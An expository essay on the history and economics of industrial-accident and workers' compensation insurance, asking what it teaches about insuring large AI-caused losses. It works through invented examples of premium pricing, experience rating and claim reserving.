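# Industrial-accident insurance as a precedent for pricing catastrophic AI losses

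## How the cost of an accident becomes an insurance premium

In liability insurance, an insurer charges a fee, the premium, and pays damages that its policyholder comes to owe to other people. For most of the nineteenth century, the main kinds of insurance were marine and fire policies, which cover the buyer's own property. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) dates the first American liability policies to the 1880s, when insurers brought the idea over from Britain. These policies protected employers against claims by injured workers.

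More than a century of industrial-accident insurance may hold lessons for pricing very large losses from artificial intelligence. Companies now deploy AI systems whose failures can hurt strangers, and some writers want insurers to charge for that danger much as they charge for the dangers of boilers and solvents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory catastrophe cover for the developers of the most advanced models. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk. Whether the comparison holds depends on how industrial-accident insurance works, which is easiest to explain with an invented accident.

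### One explosion, from blast to premium

A paint factory stores solvent next to a residential street. One night a tank explodes, injuring workers, wrecking houses and sending smoke over the town. Suppose the harm to everyone other than the firm comes to $100 million. All the sums in this example are invented.

If no law makes the firm pay, the whole $100 million is an externalised cost, meaning that it falls on people other than the firm whose activity caused it. If the law does make the firm pay, the firm has third-party liability, a duty to compensate people outside the insurance contract. Injured people file claims, the firm passes them to its insurer, and the insurer investigates them, disputes some and pays others. Claims for serious injuries may take three or four years to settle. Until then the insurer holds a reserve, which is money set aside for unpaid claims from past events. Part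 of the reserve is for harm that has happened but has not yet led to a claim, which insurers call "incurred but not reported", or IBNR.

The insurer holds a reserve for accidents that have already happened and charges a premium for those that may happen. When it sets next year's price for paint factories, its records will include one more explosion, so the price will probably go up. If this firm is still trading, its own premium may rise further through experience rating, which adjusts a policyholder's premium to reflect its past claims.

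Some of the harm never gets that far.

| What happens | Drops out | Still in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The explosion harms people outside the firm | – | $100m |
| The town pays for fire crews, hospital beds and clean-up, and no law lets it recover the money | $15m | $85m |
| Some residents fall ill years later and cannot trace the illness to the smoke | $25m | $60m |
| Households with small losses never claim | $10m | $50m |
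| Courts award $50m; the insurer pays up to its limit of $25m and the ruined firm can find only $10m | $15m | $35m |

The insurer's share of a $100 million accident is $25 million.

The third loss in the table, harm for which victims never claim, can also weaken injurers' incentive to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives an example in which a victim has lost 100 but does not sue because suing would cost 200. Had the injurer expected a suit, it would have spent 1 on care and cut the chance of harm from certainty to one in a hundred. Society bears a cost of 100 when the expected cost could have been 4, including legal fees. More lawsuits would not always help, though, because some change nobody's behaviour and the system is expensive to run. Shavell cites estimates, published between 1985 and 2000, that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration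 for every dollar a victim receives.

The last row is the judgment-proof problem: a firm cannot pay damages with money it does not have.

### Why charge the firm at all

Making a firm pay for accidents compensates the victims and also gives the firm a motive to prevent accidents. The economics behind this motive goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he argued that a business compares its costs with its own returns, and that those returns can be larger than the gain to society when the business serves a paying customer but incidentally does a "disservice" to somebody else who cannot make it pay compensation. His examples include a factory that spoils a residential area, and the police and prisons that the sale of alcohol makes necessary.

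Changing the contract between buyer and seller cannot fix this, because the injured person is not a party to it. Pigou's remedy was a tax on the harmful activity. One of his examples is close to insurance. Under Britain's National Insurance Act, an employer or water company whose neglect had caused exceptional sickness in a district could be made to pay the extra expense.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) challenges the inference that a factory should pay because it does harm. Smoke hurts the neighbours, but stopping it hurts the factory, and if the two sides can bargain cheaply, they will find the less costly arrangement whoever is initially liable. This is a serious objection for two adjoining landowners, but it has less force here because several hundred households cannot easily negotiate with a paint factory over an explosion that may never happen.

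How does liability change what the factory does? Shavell's basic model needs only three quantities: *x*, the amount the firm spends on care; *p(x)*, the chance of an accident, which falls as that spending rises; and *h*, the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the total

*x + p(x)h*

is as small as possible. Say the factory has a one-in-500 chance of exploding in any year, and better venting, at $70,000 a year, would halve it. Without the venting, the expected harm is $100 million divided by 500, or $200,000 a year. With it, the total is $70,000 plus $100,000. So the venting is worth buying, and a firm that had to pay for all the harm would reach the same answer from its own accounts. But the firm in the table and its insurer face only $35 million between them. Their total is $70,000 without the venting and $105,000 with it, and the venting stays in the catalogue.

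The premium also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability the firm pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell shows that either rule can produce the right level of care, provided the courts set the standard correctly. But under a negligence rule a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it will make too much paint in too many places. Accidents at careful firms then produce no damages for an insurer to price.

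The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a general theory of accident law on this sort of reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so it should not aim for zero accidents. One way to do this is through what he called general deterrence. As Hanson and Logue (1990) explain in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, this means working out what accidents an activity causes, charging the activity for them, and letting people decide how much of it they still want at that price. Dangerous paint, for example, becomes more expensive, and some buyers switch to another kind.

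Calabresi also wanted the law to spread the losses that remain, so that they do not ruin anyone. Insurance does this well, but the two aims conflict, as an insurer's pricing shows.

### Setting the price

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 paint factories, each with the same one-in-500 chance each year of an explosion that would cost the insurer $25 million. It expects two explosions a year and $50 million in claims, or $50,000 per factory. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, call this part of the price the pure risk premium. The insurer then adds safety loadings, for the chance of a bad year and the chance that it has the odds wrong, and another loading for expenses. If the loadings total $30,000 per factory, the full premium is $80,000.

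The main limitation of this arrangement is that an insurer prices its policyholder's expected liability, up to the limit of the policy, rather than society's loss. The same factory imposes an expected loss of $200,000 a year on other people, but the insurer is right to start from $50,000 because it will never have to pay for the rest. If a new statute let the town recover its clean-up bill, and the policy limit were high enough to cover it, the premium would rise even though the factory was no more dangerous. The loadings don't make up enough of the difference to change the firm's decision. Even if the venting halved the entire premium, the firm would save $40,000, plus about $10,000 on the damages it expects to pay itself, so it still would not spend the $70,000.

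Pooling makes it possible for the insurer to sell the policy. Each factory swaps a small chance of ruin for a steady fee. With 1,000 factories, the insurer's claims still vary widely. In about one year in twenty, five or more factories would explode, and the claims would reach at least $125 million. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing from year to year, is about 71 per cent of expected claims. With 100,000 factories, it falls to about 7 per cent. This is the law of large numbers, and it requires the accidents to be independent of one another. If every factory has fitted the same faulty valve, one flaw can produce hundreds of claims at once. Insurers call this accumulation, and selling more policies then increases the losses in the worst year.

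An insurer can also pass on part of its risk. It might bear the first $5 million of losses from any explosion and pay another company to cover losses between $5 million and $25 million. That range is called a layer, and insurance bought by insurers is called reinsurance. In *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, Cutler and Zeckhauser describe reinsurance as a way for insurers to "lay off" positions that leave them too exposed to one risk.

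Real factories differ in risk, unlike the identical ones assumed so far. Suppose the careful half have a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding and the careless half a three-in-1,000 chance. The average is still one in 500, but each careful factory now costs the insurer $25,000 and each careless one $75,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and bases everyone's premium on $50,000, the careful firms pay a third of the careless firms' insured cost. In 1970 Calabresi called this an "externality due to insufficient subcategorization". The careful firms may also notice that they are overpaying and leave, so that the insurer keeps only the factories that cost $75,000. This is adverse selection, in which the buyers who know they are bad risks are the most eager to buy insurance.

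Finer classes would solve both problems, but they would also spread losses less widely. With the finest possible classes, each firm would pay only for its own risk. Abraham credits Calabresi with setting out this trade-off clearly. Earlier scholars had mostly treated insurance as a way to share losses and had paid little attention to prevention. The insurance trade was also lukewarm about using premiums to encourage safety. C.A. Kulp, who taught insurance at the Wharton School, wrote in 1950 that safety incentives must stay "clearly secondary" to fair and adequate rates.

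### When cover makes firms careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. People worried about it before liability insurance existed. In 1873, when the US Supreme Court considered whether railways could contract out of their duty of care, it quoted a New York judge who blamed such contracts for a growing number of accidents. The Soviet Union later banned all liability insurance.

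In Shavell's analysis, an insurer that can see how much care a firm takes can charge *p(x)h*, the expected loss at that level of care, and the firm will choose the right amount of care whether or not it is fully insured. If the insurer cannot see the firm's care, the firm does better to buy partial cover, and the risk it keeps gives it some reason to be careful. Liability insurance, as Shavell puts it, "translates and modifies" the incentive without eliminating it. This result assumes that premiums match expected claims and, where care is visible, that the insurer knows how much that care reduces expected losses. Both assumptions are plausible for a tank of solvent.

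Trout lists several ways insurers can counter moral hazard: deductibles (the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays), premiums set to the individual firm's risk, monitoring, safety conditions, and refusal to insure. Whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard is disputed. Everyone accepts that they sometimes do, but critics have also found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and rewarding superficial compliance. Trout thinks insurance can help most where liability alone works badly, as when a firm is judgment-proof or expects the government to rescue it.

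Deductibles are less suited to very large losses because a typical policy charges the firm heavily for small accidents and almost nothing extra as an accident grows. Zeckhauser (1995), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, points out that this works poorly when the firm can trade the probability of a loss against its size. Our factory might replace ten small tanks with one huge one. An explosion would then be far worse, but the factory would look safer on the firm's books because it would have fewer leaks and pay fewer deductibles.

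### Which risks insurers can take on

Baruch Berliner of the Swiss Reinsurance Company proposed nine criteria of insurability in 1982, and researchers still use them. Biener and colleagues sort them into three groups. The last column applies them to the paint factories.

| Group | Criterion | Requirement | Paint factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses independent and predictable | Yes, unless they share a faulty part |
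| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Yes, with a $25m limit |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate | High, so reinsurance helps |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year | Thin: about two a year |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | Inspectors can look at the tanks |
| Market | Premium | Covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it | Probably, at $80,000 |
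| Market | Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Yes, though victims might disagree |
| Societal | Public policy | Consistent with society's values | Yes, if cover excludes arson |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover | Mostly; some US jurisdictions bar cover for punitive damages |

The first criterion, randomness, is hard to apply because it depends on what the observer knows. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, notes that a complex enough machine can produce a sequence that no simpler machine can tell from a random one. An accident that seems random to the insurer may be quite predictable to an engineer who knows the plant.

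Biener and colleagues applied Berliner's criteria to cyber risk, using 994 incidents from a database of operational losses reported between 1971 and 2009. They found that related losses, scarce data and information asymmetries were holding the market back. They were more optimistic about maximum possible loss, partly because insurers cap what they pay. A $50 million limit would have covered 92 per cent of the incidents in full. The cap reasonably answers Berliner's question, which concerns the insurer's solvency, but it leaves open who pays the losses above the limit in the other 8 per cent. A risk can therefore pass this test because someone other than the insurer bears the largest losses.

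In the same data, the median loss was $1.9 million, but the largest losses raised the mean to $40.5 million. A single case, in which $13.3 billion was laundered through a branch of the Bank of China, made up about a third of the total, though many people might not call it a cyber incident. Rare, very large losses like this one are called tail losses.

Tail losses are easily confused with long-tail claims, which surface or settle many years after their cause and need not be large. One event can cause both. The explosion is a tail loss, although most of its claims arrive within weeks, while a resident who develops a cough twenty years later and asks for $50,000 has a long-tail claim. Insurers have trouble setting premiums and finding enough capital for tail losses, and knowing how large a reserve to hold for long-tail claims.

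Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a condensed version of Berliner's criteria to AI in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. The clearest new difficulty they find is with the independence of losses, because many businesses rely on the same few underlying models. But insurability concerns only the later part of the chain, after a law has turned harm into a debt. An assessment of AI has to cover every step. When a deployed system causes harm, does the law make any firm pay? Can the victim show whether that firm should be the model provider that trained the model, the application developer that built a product on it, or the deployer that put the product to use? Does that firm, or its insurer, have the money? Can an insurer estimate the cost of claims in advance from a short record of losses? And if the firm takes more care, does its premium fall by enough to justify the expense?

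## Workers' compensation: charging employers for injuries

Workers' compensation pays employees hurt at work, and employers buy insurance to cover what they owe under it. American insurers have priced this insurance since the 1910s, so it offers a long record of what happens when a law makes firms pay for a harm and insurers set premiums to cover those payments.

### From fault to a fixed tariff

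Around 1900, an injured American worker had to show that the employer had been negligent, and even then could lose. Fishback, an economic historian, lists three defences employers had: the worker knew of the danger when taking the job, a fellow worker caused the accident, or the worker's own carelessness contributed to it. Most disputes ended in a settlement. In samples of fatal accidents, about half the families received a payment, which averaged about one year's income.

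Forty-three states replaced this system between 1911 and 1921. Fishback and Kantor (2000) trace the results in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*. Under the new laws, the employer owed benefits for any injury arising from the job, whoever was at fault. The benefits were limited, typically to two-thirds of the wage or less, with a weekly cap. In exchange, the laws protected employers from further liability, as Spieler (2016) describes in *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain*. Employers had reasons to like this deal, since large jury awards had frightened some of them and others feared that legislatures would remove their defences.

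No-fault compensation also made injuries much easier to price, because statutes set the payments in advance, while jury awards were hard to predict. New Jersey's 1911 law gave a dead worker's widow and two children 45 per cent of the worker's wage for up to 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. On the average wage of $14.83 a week, that meant $6.67 a week for nearly six years, worth about $1,840 on the day payments began.

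Fishback and Kantor combined such sums with rough accident rates for manufacturing. In a year, about two of every 1,000 workers died, ten suffered a permanent injury such as the loss of a finger or an eye, and 120 had a temporary disability that lasted longer than the waiting period for benefits. Multiplying each benefit by the frequency of the injury and adding the results gives $8.81 per worker per year in New Jersey, or 1.19 per cent of earnings. This is the pure risk premium from the paint-factory example, calculated for a whole state. The same calculation gives 2.93 per cent for North Dakota's first law and 0.87 per cent for Virginia's. Fishback and Kantor used the same accident rates for every state, so the gap comes entirely from the statutes.

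The cost to employers rose steeply. Before workers' compensation, families received on average about half a year's earnings for a worker's death, including those who got nothing. Afterwards, the figure in most states was between about two and eight years' earnings. For accidents of all kinds, estimates suggest that the new system paid 1.7 to 4 times as much as the old one. Reports of non-fatal accidents also rose sharply, which gave insurers data they had never had, but researchers still can't be sure how much of a rise in recorded injuries is real.

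The new system was also fairly cheap to run. Fishback's figures show that in 1995 it cost employers 2.1 per cent of covered payroll and paid 1.6 per cent in benefits. Overhead was therefore roughly 30 cents per dollar of benefits, compared with the dollar or more that Shavell cites for the liability system.

Who bore the cost in the end is less clear. In three dangerous industries, employers recovered part of it by paying non-union workers less, though they had less success with union members. Workers probably still gained. Insurers had struggled to sell accident cover to individual workers because they couldn't tell good risks from bad, and families had relied on savings instead. Among 7,475 working-class households surveyed around 1918, those in states with higher benefits saved noticeably less. Even when employers pay lower wages, they still have a reason to prevent accidents, provided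 their own premiums fall when they have fewer of them.

### Heinrich's hidden costs

In the 1920s Herbert W. Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company argued that compensation was the smaller part of an accident's cost to the employer. When a press crushes a worker's hand, other workers stop to help or watch, a foreman investigates, someone repairs the press, and a replacement has to learn the job. Heinrich's book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) put these indirect costs at four times the direct cost of compensation and medical payments. At that ratio, an accident that leads to a $1,000 claim costs the employer $5,000 in total.

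Safety trainers repeated Heinrich's figure for decades, but the evidence for it is poor. He worked from case files that later researchers have not been able to examine, and studies that measured the costs again found very different ratios. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied five organisations in the early 1990s, including a hospital and a North Sea oil platform, and found uninsured costs of 8 to 36 times the insured ones. Other researchers have found ratios of about one. There is no strong reason to expect the ratio to be constant, since a cut finger and a broken back might each stop a production line for an hour, while the compensation for them differs a thousandfold. A large figure was also clearly useful to Travelers, which wanted its customers to have fewer accidents.

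Heinrich's hidden costs would not belong in the premium even if the ratio were reliable, because they fall mostly on the employer and so are not externalised. A firm that loses production whenever someone is hurt already has a reason to buy machine guards, and adding the lost production to the premium would charge the firm for it twice.

### Setting an employer's premium

An insurer starts with a rate per $100 of payroll for the type of work, based on past claims across that class of job. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by California's rating bureau, gives average advisory rates for September 2022. These rates cover expected claims but leave out most of the insurer's other costs. The rate was $4.60 for construction, $4.26 for manufacturing and $3.18 for hospitality, compared with $1.56 for the whole state. A builder with a $2 million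 payroll would start from $92,000.

Payroll is a convenient measure because it grows with the number of people at risk and employers already record it. But a class rate doesn't reward care, and it gives firms a reason to describe a roofer as a clerk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, used federal accident investigations to study workers doing tasks outside their stated duties. When legislatures raised benefits, which made insurance more expensive, workers earned more for the risk of death in these "irregular tasks". Makowsky and Bacon read this as evidence that many firms evade the correct rate.

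Under schedule rating, an insurer adjusts a firm's class rate for what an inspector finds on the premises, lowering it for a guarded saw, for example, or raising it for a blocked exit. The insurer doesn't have to wait for an accident, so it can reward a precaution soon after the firm takes it, as nuclear insurers later did with inspection-based discounts for reactors. When compensation laws took effect in the coalfields, insurers and state funds inspected mines or reviewed their accident records and charged the safer ones less. Mine operators responded with first-aid teams and more safety training.

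The drawback of a rating schedule is that somebody must decide in advance what each precaution is worth, and employers will then buy whatever is on the list. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want a schedule for AI agents like one that American insurers use for fire protection.

Experience rating uses the firm's own claims. The insurer multiplies the class premium by a modifier, which in simplified form is

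*modifier = Z × (actual losses ÷ expected losses) + (1 − Z)*

Expected losses are what the class average predicts for a firm of that size. *Z*, the credibility of the firm's record, is a weight between 0 and 1. The insurer ignores the record when *Z* is 0 and relies on it alone when *Z* is 1. Suppose a firm has expected losses of $100,000, actual losses of $160,000 and a credibility of 0.4. Its modifier is 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6, or 1.24, which raises a premium of $150,000 to $186,000.

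In this example the firm's claims were $60,000 higher than expected and its premium rose by $36,000, so it pays 60 cents for each extra dollar of claims. In California the modifier covers three years of claims and leaves out the most recent year, so an accident starts to affect the premium about two years later and continues to for three years.

A higher *Z* would strengthen the incentive, but a small firm's record is mostly luck. A bakery with ten staff can go years without a claim and then have one bad burn, and an insurer can't learn much from either about how safe the bakery is. A car plant has enough claims each year that a change in its record is likely to reflect a real change in risk. Credibility therefore rises with the size of the firm, and rating bureaus leave the smallest firms out of experience rating.

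### What one very large loss does to the price

The simplified formula treats every dollar of loss alike, and real plans do not. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which runs the rating plan in most American states, splits each claim at a fixed amount. According to the North Carolina Rate Bureau, the split point there has been $25,500 since April 2025. The part of a claim below the split point is a primary loss and counts heavily; the part above it is an excess loss and counts lightly. Evans (2015), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the ... Experience Rating Plan*, gives the formula in this form:

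*modifier = 1 + Zp × (Ap − Ep) ÷ E + Ze × (Ae − Ee) ÷ E*

*Ap* and *Ae* are the firm's actual primary and excess losses, *Ep* and *Ee* are the expected ones, *E* is the expected total, and *Zp* and *Ze* are the two credibilities. The effect of the split can be shown with two firms that each have $160,000 of claims and a $150,000 class premium. For both firms, the invented weights are 0.6 for *Zp* and 0.1 for *Ze*, the split point is $25,000, and $40,000 of the $100,000 in expected losses is primary.

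| | Eight claims of $20,000 | One claim of $160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary losses | $160,000 | $25,000 |
| Excess losses | $0 | $135,000 |
| Modifier | 1.66 | 0.985 |
| Premium | $249,000 | $147,750 |

The firm with the single severe accident gets a small discount because the modifier is a forecast of future claims. How badly a worker is hurt in a fall from a ladder is largely chance, but a firm with eight falls probably has a problem with its ladders.

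NCCI can check the forecast's accuracy by ranking firms by modifier, sorting them into five equal groups, and comparing each group's later losses with the premiums it paid. If firms with high modifiers still have losses that are too high for their adjusted premiums, credibility is too low. This began to happen in the 2000s, because the split point had stayed at $5,000 while the cost of the average claim more than doubled. NCCI then raised the split point to $15,000, plus inflation, over three years. This check requires a great many firms, most of them with several years of ordinary claims.

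Rating plans also cap how much of a claim can enter the calculation. North Carolina's limits from April 2021 were $283,500 for one claim and $567,000 for all the claims from a single accident. *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*, from Oregon's state-chartered insurer SAIF, justifies the cap on the statistical ground that very large claims are outliers with little predictive value. NCCI planned to set the cap so that 95 per cent of claims involving time off work would fall below it. Evans gives the more practical reason that caps protect individual firms from sharp swings in price. The plan also excludes some catastrophic losses and caps the modifier itself.

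All this makes sense for predicting next year's ordinary claims, but it means that disasters barely affect the firm's own premium. If an explosion killed and injured enough workers to cost the insurer $20 million, only $567,000 of that, less than 3 per cent, would count towards the modifier under the North Carolina limit. An accident ten times worse would count for the same amount. The insurer has to recover the rest from its customers in general, including the firm's competitors.

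Removing the caps would do little for prevention, because hardly any firm has a disaster on its record. In the earlier example, the careful half of the paint factories had a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding each year, and the careless half had a three-in-1,000 chance. Over three years, 99.7 per cent of the careful factories and 99.1 per cent of the careless ones would have no explosion. After three years without an explosion, an insurer that began with even odds on whether a factory was careful would raise the chance only to 50.15 per cent, so it would learn far more by spending an afternoon inspecting the tanks.

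### Did the price prevent injuries?

Compensation laws gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, but workers had a little less reason to avoid them because they now lost less from an injury. In the early years, the net effect seems to have been fewer accidents in some cases and more in others.

Fishback and Kantor review studies of how compensation laws affected workplace deaths. James Chelius compared deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that the laws reduced them. Buffum reproduced this result in a reanalysis, but with a different statistical model the effect was smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. In coal mining, however, Fishback found that a compensation law was associated with a 28 per cent higher death rate, using data from the 23 leading coal states for 1903 to 1930 and controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, strikes and the use of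 cutting machines. Buffum found a 19 per cent higher rate in a separate sample.

Fishback and Kantor's explanation depends on who could prevent accidents cheaply. Mining companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to set new roof props earned less that day. A miner hurt by a falling roof could expect little or nothing under the old law, but the new law assured compensation, so more miners risked working without new props. The company could have stopped them only by hiring supervisors to walk long distances between scattered workplaces, which would have cost more than paying the claims. In a factory, by contrast, a foreman could see 60 workers in two hours, and a blade guard stayed in place once fitted.

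Fishback and Kantor insist that the miners were not worse off, since they were trading safety for higher earnings. This assumes that the miners judged the danger well. Either way, the coal mines show that charging a firm does little for safety if someone else controls the precautions. A company that deploys a rented AI model it cannot inspect may be in a similar position to the mine owner.

The best-known estimate for modern workplaces comes from *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989). Viscusi and Moore combined a 1982 national household survey with a new federal count of deaths at work, and examined how death rates varied with the benefits offered. Their results imply that the death rate would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Viscusi later gave the figure as 27 per cent in an article for Econlib, and the encyclopedia article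 *Occupational Safety* gives it as one-third.

All three versions estimate what would happen in a country without workers' compensation. Every state had a compensation law by 1948, so the researchers had to extrapolate from differences in benefits. The 27 per cent figure would also hold only if neither lawsuits nor higher wages for dangerous work took the system's place, which seems unlikely. Compared with a realistic alternative, the true effect of compensation is probably smaller. Still, deaths are hard to hide, which makes them better evidence than most injury counts. Viscusi contrasts the result with federal safety regulation, which some economists credit with reducing injuries by 2 to 4 per cent at most. One reason may be that federal safety fines came to $149 million in 2002, while employers were paying about $26 billion a year in compensation premiums.

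More recent studies have tested whether firms with more at stake under experience rating have fewer claims. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, found moderate evidence that they do. In the Californian study, which is among the most detailed, Zhang and colleagues compared 14,757 employers whose modifier had risen from below 1 to above 1, by 34 percentage points on average, with 226,177 other rated employers. Because a firm often has a better year after a very bad one whatever it does, they left out the bad year and measured changes from the year that followed. Claims fell by 3 per cent more than in the comparison group in the first year and by 8 per cent more by the third, though small firms barely reacted.

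In the same study, claims at firms receiving a modifier for the first time fell by 17 per cent more than those at similar unrated firms, but the difference was not statistically significant, mainly because few firms near the size threshold had any claims. WorkCompCentral reported that an earlier study by the research organisation RAND put the reduction in losses among newly rated firms at 6 to 9 per cent.

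Without regulation, insurers might not have created even this much incentive. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, examined how a single $10,000 claim in the previous three years affected a small Californian firm's premium. The claim raised the premium by about 15.6 per cent if the firm was in the compulsory experience-rating scheme, but insurers raised it by only about 0.5 per cent if the firm was too small for the scheme. Adjusting each small premium by hand is presumably not worth an underwriter's time. So for small firms, at least, the safety incentive came from a regulation that insurers carried out.

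The Californian studies count claims, which an employer can reduce without preventing injuries. It can press workers not to report injuries, or pay medical bills itself. It can also use agency workers for dangerous jobs, so that their injuries count on the agency's record. Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*, a page from a Canadian advocacy group, blames experience rating for encouraging this. Californian construction firms have an even stronger incentive to keep claims down, because some projects accept bids only from firms with a low enough modifier. Construction firms also had the largest fall in claims in the study by Zhang and colleagues. NCCI's formula leaves out 70 per cent of the cost of claims that involve only medical treatment, so that employers have less to gain from hiding them.

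Some of the fall in claims may reflect suppression rather than fewer injuries. Neuhauser and colleagues reasoned that small claims are the easiest to hide, so suppression should raise the average cost of the claims that remain. They concluded that the reduction they had found was a real safety effect. However, their test would miss suppression by an employer that discouraged claims of every size.

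Evidence from Ontario is less encouraging. In 2004 the province made premiums depend much more heavily on each firm's own claims. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Claim rates fell after the change, but in line with existing trends. Only some kinds of claim changed with the incentive, and only in some periods, which suggested that firms were focusing on managing claims and costs. Emile Tompa similarly said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?* that the scheme seemed to influence what employers did after an injury more than whether they prevented it.

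Experience rating probably does prevent some injuries. The better Californian estimates cluster below 10 per cent, and an unknown part of that is paperwork.

### The injuries and illnesses that other people pay for

An employer's premium can reflect only the costs that workers' compensation pays, which are a small share of the total. J. Paul Leigh, an economist at the University of California, Davis, estimated that work injuries and illnesses in the United States cost about $250 billion in 2007. Around $67 billion of this was medical care, and most of the rest was lost earnings and lost work at home. Leigh and James Marcin then estimated who bore these costs.

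| Who paid | Share of the 2007 cost |
|---|---|
| Workers and their families | 50% |
| Workers' compensation | 21% |
| Private health insurance | 13% |
| Federal government | 11% |
| State and local government | 5% |

Accounts from the following decade still put the compensation system's share of the costs at about a fifth, partly based on the same work. The share would be well below 100 per cent even if every injured worker claimed, because the laws replace only part of a wage and pay nothing for unpaid work at home. Leigh's total also leaves out pain and grief, so the share would be even lower if those were counted.

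Disease accounts for much of the gap. Leigh attributed about 53,000 deaths in 2007 to occupational illness and about 5,600 to injuries. In an earlier study, Leigh and John Robbins compared medical research on work-related disease with compensation records from up to 16 states. They estimated that workers' compensation did not cover 46,000 to 93,000 deaths and $8 billion to $23 billion in medical costs in 1999.

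Proof is now a bigger obstacle to compensation for occupational disease than the law. California began covering occupational disease in 1915, 23 states covered at least some diseases by 1939, and all states did by the 1980s. Accidents are easier to prove because they usually have a date, a place and a witness. A cancer may appear thirty years after the exposure, in a retired worker who smoked and had four employers, and the doctor may never ask about those jobs. Some states also bar claims filed too long after the worker left the job.

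When a government decides to pay for an old disease, many years of claims can arrive at once. Congress set up a federal programme in 1969 for coal miners with black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. Fishback's figures show payments to survivors of dead workers rising from 0.05 per cent of covered wages in 1970 to 0.12 per cent in 1973, as families bereaved over many years joined the system within three years. By then no premium could change how much dust those miners had breathed. Viscusi makes the same point about asbestos, for which firms became liable decades after the exposure, under legal rules they could not have foreseen.

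## Reserves for harm that surfaces years later

Most general liability policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. So at the end of each year, the insurer has to estimate what it still owes for that year, including to people who haven't filed a claim yet. If the estimate is too low, the insurer reports profits it hasn't made and will probably set next year's premium too low.

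Insurers have far less to estimate in some kinds of insurance than in others. In an actuarial textbook on unpaid claims, Friedland compares two kinds of American cover at the end of 2007. Insurers had already paid 91 per cent of the expected final cost of that year's damage to cars, but only 1 per cent for medical malpractice, where 93 per cent was incurred but not reported (IBNR).

Actuaries often use IBNR ("incurred but not reported") to cover more than unreported claims. In 1972, Bornhuetter and Ferguson argued in *The Actuary and IBNR* that it should also include the extra cost of claims already on file that turn out worse than expected. If a back injury looks like a $20,000 claim in March and needs surgery in November, the insurer has set aside too little, just as it would have if the worker had not yet reported the injury.

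### Two ways to estimate the bill

The chain-ladder method starts with a table of past payments, which actuaries call a triangle. Each row covers one accident year, the year in which the harm happened. The invented figures below show, in millions of dollars, the total the insurer had paid by the end of each year.

| Accident year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
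| 2023 | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| 2024 | 120 | 240 | |
| 2025 | 110 | | |

Between the first and second columns, combined payments for 2023 and 2024 grew from 220 to 440, a factor of 2.0. Between the second and third, payments for 2023 grew from 200 to 250, a factor of 1.25. If the insurer pays nothing after the third year, it can multiply each year's payments by the growth still to come.

| Accident year | Paid so far | Remaining growth | Expected final cost | Unpaid |
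|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 250 | 1.00 | 250 | 0 |
| 2024 | 240 | 1.25 | 300 | 60 |
| 2025 | 110 | 2.0 × 1.25 = 2.50 | 275 | 165 |
| Total | | | | 225 |

The insurer needs a reserve of $225 million, which includes the IBNR. To calculate the IBNR separately, an actuary repeats the steps with reported claims, which are payments plus the claims department's estimates for open cases.

The method works well when there are many claims and little changes. Friedland applies it to American private car insurance for 2007, once using payments and once using reported claims, and the two estimates of the final cost differ by about 3 per cent.

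The method is weakest for the newest year, because the insurer multiplies a small early figure by a large factor. If one extra claim of $40 million had settled in December 2025, payments would have been $150 million and the expected final cost $375 million, raising the reserve for that year by $60 million. If the insurer had paid nothing, the same arithmetic would give a reserve of zero.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson's alternative uses an estimate made before any claims arrived. Suppose that, when the insurer set its premiums for 2025, it expected claims of $400 million. A growth factor of 2.5 means that it normally pays 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 per cent, of the final cost in the first year, so 60 per cent is still to come:

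*unpaid = (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5) × 400 = 240*

The expected final cost is now 110 + 240, or $350 million. The credibility formula from experience rating gives the same result, with a weight of 0.4 on the chain-ladder figure of 275 and 0.6 on the prior estimate of 400. As the year ages, the weight on actual payments rises.

A cruder option is to treat the 400 as certain and subtract what the insurer has paid, leaving 290. In *A Bayesian Credibility Formula for IBNR Counts*, Robbin combines all three approaches, with weights that change as the year ages. Robbin's formula estimates the number of claims still to come, but the three estimates have the same form when applied to money.

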